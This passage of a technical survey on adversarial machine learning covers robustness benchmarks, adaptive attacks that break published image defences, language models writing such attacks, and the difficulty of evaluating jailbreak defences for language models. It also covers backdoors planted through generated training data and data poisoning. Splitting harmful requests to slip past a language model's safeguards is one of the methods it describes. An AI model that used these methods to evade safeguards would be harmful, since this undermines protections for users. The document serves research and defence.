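| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

TRADES gained nine points of robust accuracy over the 2017 method on the same type of network and lost two points of clean accuracy. Its budget was slightly smaller, about 7.9/255. Most of the later progress came from data. Four of the rows use the same large network, and its robust accuracy rises from 57% to almost 71% with more or better training images. The training recipes also changed between these papers, so data may not account for the whole rise. Clean accuracy also rose, which fits the theorem by Schmidt and colleagues that robustness can require far more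 examples than ordinary accuracy does.

The added images come from generative models, which produce new images that resemble the real ones. Their quality matters as well as their number. In 2023, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million images from a better generator reached 67.31%, beating the much larger network trained with 100 million older ones.

Increasing network size also improves robustness. In 2021 Gowal and colleagues trained three networks with 100 million generated images each, and robust accuracy rose from 58.50% for a small network to 63.38% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for a WideResNet-70-16. How a network divides its size between depth and width also matters. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023) derived a rule for this split from experiments in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, and their networks consistently outperformed standard wide ones.

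The most robust networks now train mainly on images generated by another model. Bartoldson and colleagues used seven generated images for every real one, and a network they trained only on generated images still reached 71.7% robust accuracy. Someone who tampered with the generator could therefore alter most of the training data. A backdoor planted this way would not necessarily lower a RobustBench score, because the test images would not contain the trigger.

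Robust accuracy rose fastest at the start, by about 15 points between the 2018 entry and the best 2019 entry, which used extra unlabelled photographs. It rose by about 14 points over the next five years. When Bunzel counted the models on the CIFAR-10 list in 2026, none was newer than 2024.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether scale alone could close the remaining gap. They used the TRADES loss to train eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images. Seven versions of the image generators supplied images of different quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance. This distance compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. It was 35.54 for the worst generator and 1.65 for the best. The study took 238 training runs.

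They then fitted formulas to the loss on test images. With perfect generated data, the main formula is

$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last term, $E$, is the loss that remains however large both become. For imperfect data, $B$ and $E$ also depend on picture quality. The formula correctly predicted the loss for two generators that the researchers had left out of the fit, although it fitted poorly when they included the worst one. A more complicated formula handled all seven generators and led to similar conclusions.

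The fits implied that the previous leading network, which had 267 million weights, was too large for the number of images it was trained on. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59%, about one percentage point higher. Using more computation produced the current leader, at 73.71%.

Bartoldson and colleagues convert their predicted loss into accuracy and estimate that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of 2024. Their leading model needed a little over $10^{21}$, so the estimate extrapolates to about a billion times more computation than the largest run. It also assumes one family of networks and one training method. The study gives good evidence that scaling up the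 2024 method alone would take an impractical amount of computation, but much weaker evidence that the ceiling is 90% rather than, say, 85% or 95%.

### Altered pictures that people also get wrong

A ceiling below 100% could mean that some attacked images no longer match their labels. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack, including any it already misclassified without an attack. Three team members labelled the altered versions and then the originals, and rated their confidence as high or low. GPT-4 also labelled the altered versions.

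The human participants' average accuracy was 25% lower on the altered pictures than on the originals. If they had correctly labelled all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The corresponding figure for GPT-4 is 85.31%.

Bartoldson and colleagues classed an altered picture as valid if two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This rule made 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the judges chose the same wrong class, and many of these clearly showed an animal or object of that class. The others showed nothing recognisable. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%.

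Three judges from the research team are too few to establish a human score, and the comparison is unequal because AutoAttack searched for changes that would fool the network, not the judges. The 90% figure also depends on which network the attack targeted. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues (2023), who found that changes fool people more easily when the attacked network is robust. The share of invalid pictures may therefore grow as networks improve, and the match between the human estimate and the predicted ceiling could be a coincidence. Still, the experiment shows that a change of 8/255 can alter what a 32-by-32-pixel picture appears to depict, so 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark.

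Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that networks are closer to human performance than people had thought. Salvatore and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion with a different measure. They considered every image that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 0.9, rather than looking near real photographs. To sample this set for the class "cat", they started from many random noise images and followed the gradient until the network classified each image as a cat with high confidence. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which the samples vary.

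For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy, the set of images assigned to one class had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, whereas real photographs of one class varied in only about 10. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions fills most of the space of images, so every image lies close to one that the network classifies as a cat. In a simplified model, the squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension rises from very low to the maximum. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust networks' sets had far more dimensions than real photographs. Images sampled from the sets began to look right to people only for the few classes with the lowest dimensions.

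Part of that correlation follows from the sampling method. If a tiny change is enough to make the network confidently classify noise as "cat", the samples stay close to the noise they came from and vary as much as that noise does. The dimension is then partly another measure of how easily small changes fool the network. The result still adds to the benchmark scores by showing that networks with good scores near real photographs can be confidently wrong on images with no recognizable content.

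### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks rarely report the clean accuracy that the same network achieves without adversarial training. Bunzel compared the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinarily trained models of the same or a closely related design, using published accuracies. The average loss in clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 budget and 8.5 points on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 it was 17.5 points, or 14.0 when Bunzel counted only exact matches in design. With a weaker $L_2$ budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the average loss was 3.5 points. Only two models did better than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

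On CIFAR-10, the average robust model misclassifies about 12.5% of unaltered pictures, compared with about 5% for its ordinary counterpart. The newest models do better than that average. The 2023 WideResNet-70-16 in the table above has 93.25% clean accuracy, about two points below Bunzel's reference value for it. However, that reference comes from a smaller network, and ordinary training on the same 50 million generated pictures might well have produced a higher value. It is therefore uncertain how much clean accuracy the best models lose through adversarial training.

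### Small budgets and real attackers

Robust accuracy applies only to the kinds and sizes of change tested. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack exceeded that size. Training against one norm can help against another, but the training objective does not ensure this. The same network kept fairly good accuracy under $L_2$ changes of up to 4.5, some of them large enough to confuse a person. However, even an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 allows a single pixel value to change by about sixteen times the 8/255 limit, and training within that limit never includes such a change.

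Real attackers can do more than make small, bounded changes to an input. In *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) also list physical alterations and changes guided by human perception. They note that attacks on language models typically work through the content of a text, which has no equivalent of a per-pixel limit.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argue that most work on defences studies a game unrelated to any specific security problem. Few attackers need their changes to be invisible. A spammer only has to deliver a message that still sells the product, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. An attacker may not have to alter anything, because a classifier with a nonzero error rate already misclassifies some natural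 inputs.

The usual reply is that a small budget is a minimal test. Mądry and colleagues call robustness against a well-defined class of attackers a stepping stone towards fully resistant models, and describe better measures of visual similarity as an important direction for research. The reply holds when an attacker can make every change within the budget and others besides, because accuracy against that attacker cannot be higher than accuracy within the budget. A model that fails the small test will also fail the real one, although a model that passes may still fail. This argument applies to someone who uploads an image file and controls each pixel, but not to someone who puts a sticker on a road sign, because they cannot set the pixels in the car's camera one by one.

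The minimal test can also lead developers in the wrong direction, because adversarial training usually adds errors on unaltered images. Suppose an attacker may submit any of ten unaltered photographs and needs the model to misclassify only one. If errors are independent, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model with a 5% error rate makes at least one mistake 40% of the time, while the average adversarially trained model, with a 12.5% error rate, does so 74% of the time.

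## Re-tests of published defences by attackers who adapt to them

The people who design a defence usually also choose the attack that produces its reported robust accuracy. Showing that a defence works is harder than refuting it, because a critic needs only one successful attack within the budget. Since 2016 researchers have therefore re-tested other people's published defences by working out why existing attacks fail against them and building adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. These attacks have often reduced the reported robustness to almost nothing. Researchers can test poisons in a similar way, but there the learner adapts, as when Radiya-Dixit and colleagues chose training methods that defeated Fawkes and LowKey.

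### Defensive distillation

One early case was defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. The trainer fits a first network to the ordinary labels, records its soft labels for the training images, and fits a second network to those. Only the second network goes into use. During training, both networks turn their scores $Z_i$ into probabilities with the formula

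$$p_i=\frac{e^{Z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$ is high, for example 100. In use, $T$ goes back to 1. On one network, the success rate of an attack fell from 95% to less than 0.5%, and the gradients that the attack relies on shrank by a factor of $10^{30}$.

Defensive distillation is meant to protect a student network from altered inputs after training. The same people control both the teacher and the student, and they train the student on the teacher's actual outputs, so the method doesn't involve misleading the student, despite its name.

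In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) worked out why the attack had failed. A network that trains with its scores divided by $T = 100$ learns to make them about 100 times larger. The sum of the scores' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When $T$ returns to 1, the probabilities become almost exactly 0 or 1.

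Suppose an ordinary network with two classes scores the correct class 5 higher than the wrong one. The wrong class then has a probability of 0.7%, and the attacker can measure how a small change to the image raises it. After distillation the lead is 500 and the probability of the wrong class is about $10^{-217}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is also zero, so the attacker can't use it to choose a perturbation. But a perturbation that would have turned the lead of 5 into −1 now turns the lead of 500 into −100, so the label still changes. The attacker can recover the gradient by dividing the scores by 100.

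The published attack followed the scores rather than the probabilities, which caused a different problem. It gave a change in the score of a class with no chance of winning as much weight as a change in the leading class's score, and larger scores made this worse. With both problems fixed, Carlini and Wagner's version gave 96.4% of MNIST digits a chosen wrong label against a distilled network, changing 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels. Because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, the comparison doesn't prove that distillation does harm, but it showed no sign that distillation protects a network. Their more powerful search for small changes succeeded on every distilled and undistilled network they tried.

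In the same month, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) that the method did stop the fast gradient sign method and the attack they had first tested it on. Both sets of results can be right, since the defence stops attacks that nobody has adapted to it. According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), the designers of defensive distillation later revised it to try to avoid the problem of hidden gradients.

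### Ten detectors

Some defences try to detect altered images and reject them, which seems easier than classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers and evaded them all by choosing a suitable loss function for each. Many of the detectors failed even against an attacker who did not know about them. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combining several weak detectors gave little more protection than each gave alone.

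Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) why detectors look better than they are. An attack that searches for the smallest change leaves the image unusually close to the decision boundary, while projected gradient descent tends to make the network unusually confident. A detector can pick up either pattern, but a different attack need not produce it. One detector was supposed to catch 71.4% of altered CIFAR-10 images by adding noise and measuring how the network's scores changed. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary picture of another class and altered their image until the network gave both nearly the same scores. After they also adjusted the attack for the noise, the detector caught none of the altered images.

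### How a defence can hide the gradient

Defensive distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence hides the useful gradient from the attacker without removing the model's errors. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for gradient masking in all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand white-box attacks without offering a proof. Seven relied on it. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly. They also identified three ways a defence can hide its gradient.

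Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 changes nothing, but raising it to 0.71 adds another 1. Because the encoding changes in steps, the gradient an attacker would follow is zero between them. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's prediction and replaced the steps with a smooth ramp only to compute the gradient. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to about 8/255, accuracy under attack fell from the reported 50% to 0%.

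Other defences add randomness. One resized each photograph and padded its edges at random before classifying it. Its designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and called a wider search over the random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of those choices at each step of their attack, and accuracy fell to 0%.

The third way is to put a very long computation in front of the classifier, so that the gradient vanishes or explodes on its way back. PixelDefend used a generative model to replace each picture with a more probable one nearby. Because the cleaned picture is close to the original, Athalye and colleagues could compute the gradient as if the cleaning stage left the picture unchanged. Their attack reduced accuracy from 46% to 9%.

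They also list five symptoms that should make a tester suspicious:

- A single gradient step does more damage than many steps, which suggests that the longer search is stuck.
- An attacker without the weights does better than one who has them.
- Some accuracy remains when the attacker may change the image without limit.
- Random changes find errors that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not produce more errors.

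Each symptom shows that the attack is performing worse than it should, but the absence of symptoms is much weaker evidence that the attack is working properly. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that people had begun to treat the absence of all five symptoms as proof that a defence does not mask its gradients. The list does not cover every case, as Athalye and colleagues had warned.

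### Thirteen defences whose designers had tried to adapt

These criticisms changed how people tested defences. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and got past every one, though some kept part of their robustness. Some of their CIFAR-10 results follow, with a budget of 8/255 or very close to it, except for the networks trained to differ, which were tested at 0.01.

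| How the defence works | Reported robust accuracy | After the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the largest values in each layer, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Several networks each predict part of a code for the class | 57% | under 5% |
| Several networks, trained to differ from each other | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixes the input with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image, with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% |
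| One adversarially trained detector for each class | 55% | 37% |

The attacks needed no new techniques. For the networks trained to differ, Tramèr and colleagues started with the designers' own attack, which had stopped too early, after ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running the attack for 250 steps cut it to 10%. Making three attempts per image cut it to 7%, and a different kind of attack, repeated a few times, fooled the networks on the remaining images.

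Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the last defence in the table to survive, and write that its designers seemed to have done everything right. The defence accepts an image if the detector for the winning class gives a high enough score. The designers' attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could do so by raising every score together, which leaves the winner unchanged. A better attack chose one wrong class, raised its score and lowered its strongest rival's, then repeated this for every other wrong class. More steps and more starting points lowered accuracy by only one further point, so 37% may be close to the defence's true accuracy under attack, although testing with attacks can't prove this.

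Several defences made adversarial training less effective. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported robust accuracy of 80%. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, while adversarial training alone kept 47% in their tests. The network that rebuilds images fell to 32%, although a network of the same design keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone. This is probably because masking also weakens the attack used during training, and adversarial training needs a strong attack.

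Athalye and colleagues ask designers to state exactly what the attacker knows and may change, to make claims that others can test, and to release their code and trained model. Tramèr and colleagues add that the attack should cover the whole defence, use a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success, and run until further steps stop helping. A fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack makes models easier to compare, but cannot replace attacks adapted to each defence.

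### Language models as re-testers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Five years later, Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested how well language models could automate them (*AutoAdvExBench*, 2025). They gave each model a defence's code, 1,000 images and a budget, and asked it to write an attack. They counted an attack as successful if it cut the defence's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unmodified images.

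The researchers started from 211 papers on defences with public code but could run the code of only 46, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. Those 46 papers supplied 51 implementations. For comparison, the researchers added 24 defences that had been rewritten as tidy exercises for students. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, did best on the real code, breaking 11 of the 51 implementations, and also broke 13 of the 24 exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 exercises but only six or nine of the real implementations (the paper gives both figures).

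Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran 31 of the 51 real defences in the form an attack needs and computed gradients for 22. A single gradient step worked against 13, and a many-step attack worked against 11. Awkward code and hidden gradients therefore stopped it on most of the defences before it could start the attack itself. Trying one defence cost about \$0.51 to \$3.74, depending on the model.

A success here does not prove that a defence is broken, because the team may have run some defences with poor settings. Successful attacks on some of the defences had also been published, and the models could have seen them in training, although giving a model the relevant attack paper hardly improved its results. The models, from 2024 and early 2025, are far behind current ones, so 11 out of 51 is a poor guide to what automated testing could do now.

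### Defences for language models

Studies of image defences had a clear test of whether an attack succeeded, which was whether it produced a wrong label within a stated budget. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks on large language models (LLMs) lack such a clear test. An earlier version had the milder title *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*.

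Attackers often try to make a language model produce harmful text, but "harmful" has no formal definition. The attack also has no natural limit. Restricting an image attack to changes of 8/255 per pixel value keeps a cat looking like a cat, whereas developers want a language model to withhold dangerous instructions whatever the user types. Searching for the worst input is also harder, because text consists of separate symbols and has no smooth gradient to follow. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks by hand than automated methods do. A language-model defence that withstands an automated attack has therefore passed a weaker test than an image classifier that withstands projected gradient descent.

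Scoring adds further errors. Researchers often ask a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, it can score almost perfectly because both models miss the same harmful answers. A model that refuses everything is perfectly safe by this measure, so testers also have to check that the defended model is still useful. Many companies change their models without notice, so nobody can repeat the test on the same version afterwards.

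Poisoning is particularly hard to study. To measure what a poison did, a researcher needs a second model trained on clean data, and one training run for a large language model can cost millions of dollars. These models also go through several stages of training, and a later stage may overwrite what a poison did in an earlier one.

Rando and colleagues consider the objection that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. They also consider whether stopping a harmful answer might be easier than classifying images, since the answer is unwanted in every context. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, which makes it hard to define or test what it means for a model never to give a harmful answer. Their case that evaluation has become harder is convincing, but the claim of no progress at all is more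 doubtful, since they accept that newer models are generally harder to attack and say that progress against the worst attacks has been slight. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested published language-model defences with attacks adapted to them, and most of the defences failed.

### Weighing the failures

By 2025, Carlini and colleagues had counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples that later tests had shown to be ineffective. This is good evidence that robust accuracy measured with a weak test means little, especially if the defence makes gradients hard to compute, though it is not evidence that robustness is impossible. The published re-tests don't give a failure rate for the whole field, because the thirteen defences re-tested in 2020 were chosen to illustrate different ideas, and attackers rarely publish papers about defences they could not break.

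Adversarial training has largely withstood re-testing. Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the CIFAR-10 result that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017, and the method's later RobustBench score is within two points of the original figure. Of the defences that Athalye and colleagues tested in 2018, only adversarial training and a close variant did not mask their gradients. They left out two defences that came with proofs. An attack within the certified budget can't overturn a valid certificate, although it can expose a mistake in the proof or the code.

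Defenders can also reply that a defence without any guarantee may still be worth having if it makes attacks harder. The designers of one defence in the 2018 round, which rebuilds a photograph from patches of clean ones, suggested to Athalye and colleagues that it might work better against an attacker who does not know exactly how the patching works. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) treats it as an open question whether defences that fail against a fully informed attacker still help against a less informed one. Rando and colleagues accept that companies protect users by combining several safeguards and keeping the details secret, but warn that secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding weaknesses.

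Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence does not make a model more robust if it only increases the computing time of an attack, for example from one second to ten. This is a sensible rule for measuring robustness, but an operator may reasonably care about the increase if it makes an attack cost more than the attacker stands to gain. However, attacks often take less effort after the first success. Breaking a new defence may take an expert several days, but anyone can reuse the code afterwards, and both Athalye and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues published theirs.

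An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on how many attempts they get. One randomised defence in the 2020 round of re-tests misclassified unaltered images 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image until the network made a mistake. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) raises this objection to random defences in general. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker will succeed 23% of the time against a system that locks them out after five attempts, and more than 99% of the time against one that allows a hundred.

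## Experiments that train new models on perturbed images

A perturbation that fools a trained network may exploit a quirk of that network, or it may change a pattern that actually predicts the class. Researchers can distinguish between these possibilities by training a new network on the perturbed images and testing it on clean ones. These experiments are also directly relevant to poisoning, because they measure how a perturbation designed to fool a trained network affects another network during training.

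### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial examples exist because ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, however fragile. They define a feature as a function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if

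$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho \quad\text{for some } \rho>0,$$

and robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0.$$

A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second, as the weak values do in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues.

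For their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only non-robust features match the labels. They chose a target class for each image, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary trained network put it in that class, then relabeled it as that class. A picture of a dog, changed too little for a person to notice, might be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled images. Their second dataset, Restricted ImageNet, groups some of ImageNet's photographs into a few broad classes.

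| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target fixed by original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is more striking, although its accuracy is lower. If the rule turns every dog into a "cat", every training picture labelled "cat" shows a dog. A network that learned from what people see in the pictures would call clean dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The new network instead recognised many real cats, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that natural pictures of cats also contain.

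With random targets, some of the accuracy could come from visible features, because the perturbation may also strengthen these slightly. Ilyas and colleagues cite Goh, who measured this effect and found that it accounts for only a small amount of accuracy. The effect is an even less plausible explanation for the results with fixed targets, because a model that learned from the visible content would predict the wrong class.

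The result also suggests that attacks transfer because different networks learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

### Defects of a single network

Nakkiran (2019) soon constructed adversarial examples that do not work this way, though Ilyas and colleagues had not claimed that all of them do. His attack pushes one network towards the target class while keeping several other networks, trained in the same way, at the correct class. The resulting perturbation fools the first network but hardly transfers to others.

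Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). New networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples reached 62.0% clean accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed targets, which broadly confirms the earlier result. Networks trained on Nakkiran's non-transferable kind reached 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing. After slight cropping, rotation or recolouring, ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, whereas 85.7% of the non-transferable ones went back to the correct class.

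To find out how common such defects are, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged their predictions. They measured how far this average moved between the original picture and the altered one, then divided by the typical difference between clean pictures of the two classes. A result of 1 means the alteration moved the average as much as a full change of class would. A result near 0 means the average barely moved, so the attack exploited a flaw specific to the attacked network. The table gives the share of successful attacks with a result below 0.10, the loosest of the three cut-offs they report.

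| Budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

Both sides of the dispute are therefore right, but for perturbations of different sizes. Very small perturbations often exploit a defect of one network. At the usual limit of 8/255, an attack on an ordinary network nearly always changes patterns that other networks of the same design also use. The measure counts whatever transfers between these networks as a feature of the data, but they could also share a flaw that comes from their design. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between these two kinds of attack.

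Their distinction helps explain sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. Networks trained this way resist small perturbations somewhat better, and other researchers had suggested that they learn more robust features. Crawford and colleagues found that these networks had fewer defects but that their features were no more robust. The average change needed to alter the sister networks' output was 0.013 per pixel value, about 3.3/255, the same as for an ordinary network. Adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

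### Are fragile patterns useful to other learners?

A pattern may help a classifier without containing much information about the object. If someone adds a small square to the corner of every cat picture, the square becomes an excellent predictor of the label, though it has nothing to do with cats. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) suspect that non-robust features are similar, and they tested whether other learning methods can use them.

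Li and colleagues built two versions of CIFAR-10 using a method introduced by Ilyas and colleagues. The method changes an unrelated starting picture until a trained network's internal representation of it matches that of a chosen image, then gives it that image's label. The new pictures contain mainly non-robust features if the network was trained in the ordinary way, and mainly robust ones if it was adversarially trained. On each version, Li and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier and three networks that learn without labels, one by matching different views of the same picture, one by filling in hidden patches, and one by removing noise. They then used a linear classifier to test how well each network's internal representation separates the classes.

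In the worst case among the four methods, the robust version gave 79.1% of the accuracy the same method reached with natural images, and the non-robust version gave only 30.7%. The original paper had found the two versions almost equally useful for ordinary classification. Adversarial examples transferred well between classifiers of different designs, but poorly between networks trained by different methods.

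Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts than to real features. Their experiments support a narrower claim than their title, because they extracted the features from classifiers and tested them on other kinds of learner. A classifier trained on labels can still learn from such shortcuts, so a poisoner can use them to mislead it.

Later experiments gave less support to a related claim by Ilyas and colleagues, that ordinary training on the robust version produces a fairly robust network. This would mean that robustness can come from the data alone. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the network had 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 83.2% and 61.6% for an adversarially trained network under the same attacks. Li and colleagues likewise found little robustness under AutoAttack. Crawford and colleagues found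 that the new network again relied on fragile features, even though its training pictures came from a robust network.

### The same perturbations with the original labels

Fowl and colleagues perturbed training images in much the same way but left the labels alone. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers, on clean CIFAR-10 and froze it. They ran 250 steps of projected gradient descent on every training image, within the usual limit of 8/255, to make the frozen network misclassify it. Every picture of a dog still looked like a dog and had the label "dog". A new ResNet-18 trained on these pictures classified 6.25% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.56% after training on the originals.

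The poisoner did not need to know which network the learner would use. The same images reduced the accuracy of four other network designs to between 6.11% and 10.98%. A perturbation budget of 4/255 did less damage, leaving accuracy between 34% and 53%. Random noise of up to 8/255 had little effect, leaving accuracy at 90.52%, so the direction of the change matters, as it does in evasion.

An accuracy of 6.25% is worse than guessing, which suggests that the network has learned something false. Three other results support this. The poisoned network classified 99.99% of its perturbed training pictures correctly, but only 6.16% of the clean versions. When Fowl and colleagues pushed every class towards one fixed wrong class, the new network's mistakes matched those pairings. For example, if the perturbations pushed dogs towards "cat", the new network classified clean pictures of cats as dogs.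 And when they replaced the labels with the classes that the frozen network assigned to the perturbed pictures, the accuracy of a new ResNet-18 rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

The relabelling result is close to that of Ilyas and colleagues. A perturbed image of a dog contains faint cat patterns. Labelling it "dog" trains a new network to associate those patterns with dogs, whereas relabelling it "cat" trains the network on the association that holds in natural images. Fowl and colleagues considered whether the new labels might reveal the frozen network's decision boundaries regardless of the images. They had the frozen network label photographs of house numbers and trained a new network on them, but it did not reach comparable accuracy on CIFAR-10. Relabelling does not help a victim, who would need the frozen network or clean data to train a similar one.

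On ImageNet, the choice of wrong class mattered more. Untargeted perturbations, which aim for any wrong class, cut the new network's accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, while perturbations aimed at a fixed wrong class for each original class cut it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that an untargeted attack moves most pictures into a few of the thousand classes. If so, the added patterns carry little information about the label, and the new network can ignore them.

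### Why clean images become adversarial examples

In the earlier example with a threshold on a line, pushing the training points towards the threshold by 0.4 had no effect because the class means were 4 away from the threshold and stayed on their own sides. A push of more than 4 would have swapped the classes, and the learner would have learned the rule backwards. In an image, many fragile patterns differ so little between classes that a tiny perturbation can swap them.

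Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, analyse a simple model of this, similar to the task of Tsipras and colleagues. Each input has one strong value with mean $y$, where $y$ is the label, and $d$ weak values with mean $\eta y$, all with standard deviation 1. The best classifier weights each value by its mean for label $+1$. With $\eta=0.01$ and $d=40{,}000$, its score on an input with that label averages $1+40{,}000\times0.01^2=5$. The standard deviation of the score is $\sqrt5$, or 2.24, which gives 98.7% accuracy.

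The poisoner now subtracts $0.02y$ from every weak value, which changes its mean to $-0.01y$. The best classifier for this data gives the weak values negative weights. It is again 98.7% accurate on data like its training set, so testing it on such data does not reveal the poisoning. On clean inputs, however, its score for label $+1$ averages $1-4=-3$, and its accuracy is 9%.

An evader who made the same change to test inputs would also reduce the original classifier's accuracy to 9%. In both cases, the classifier has learned one version of the weak values and then receives the other, and the change is the same size in both directions. A clean picture is therefore an adversarial example for the poisoned network. It lies within 8/255 of a picture that the network classifies correctly, but the network gives it a different label.

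The model also shows why correct labels and visible content do not protect the learner. The strong value still points to the right class after poisoning, but alone it would give only 84% accuracy. Ordinary training relies heavily on the weak values because together they predict the label better.

### Data that leave nothing to learn

In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) perturb training images to lower the loss rather than raise it. They wanted to let people post photographs that no company could use for training. Training uses the gradient of the loss to change the weights, so if a network already gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, the loss is only 0.001 and the picture has almost no further influence.

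The method solves a problem in which both levels minimise the same loss:

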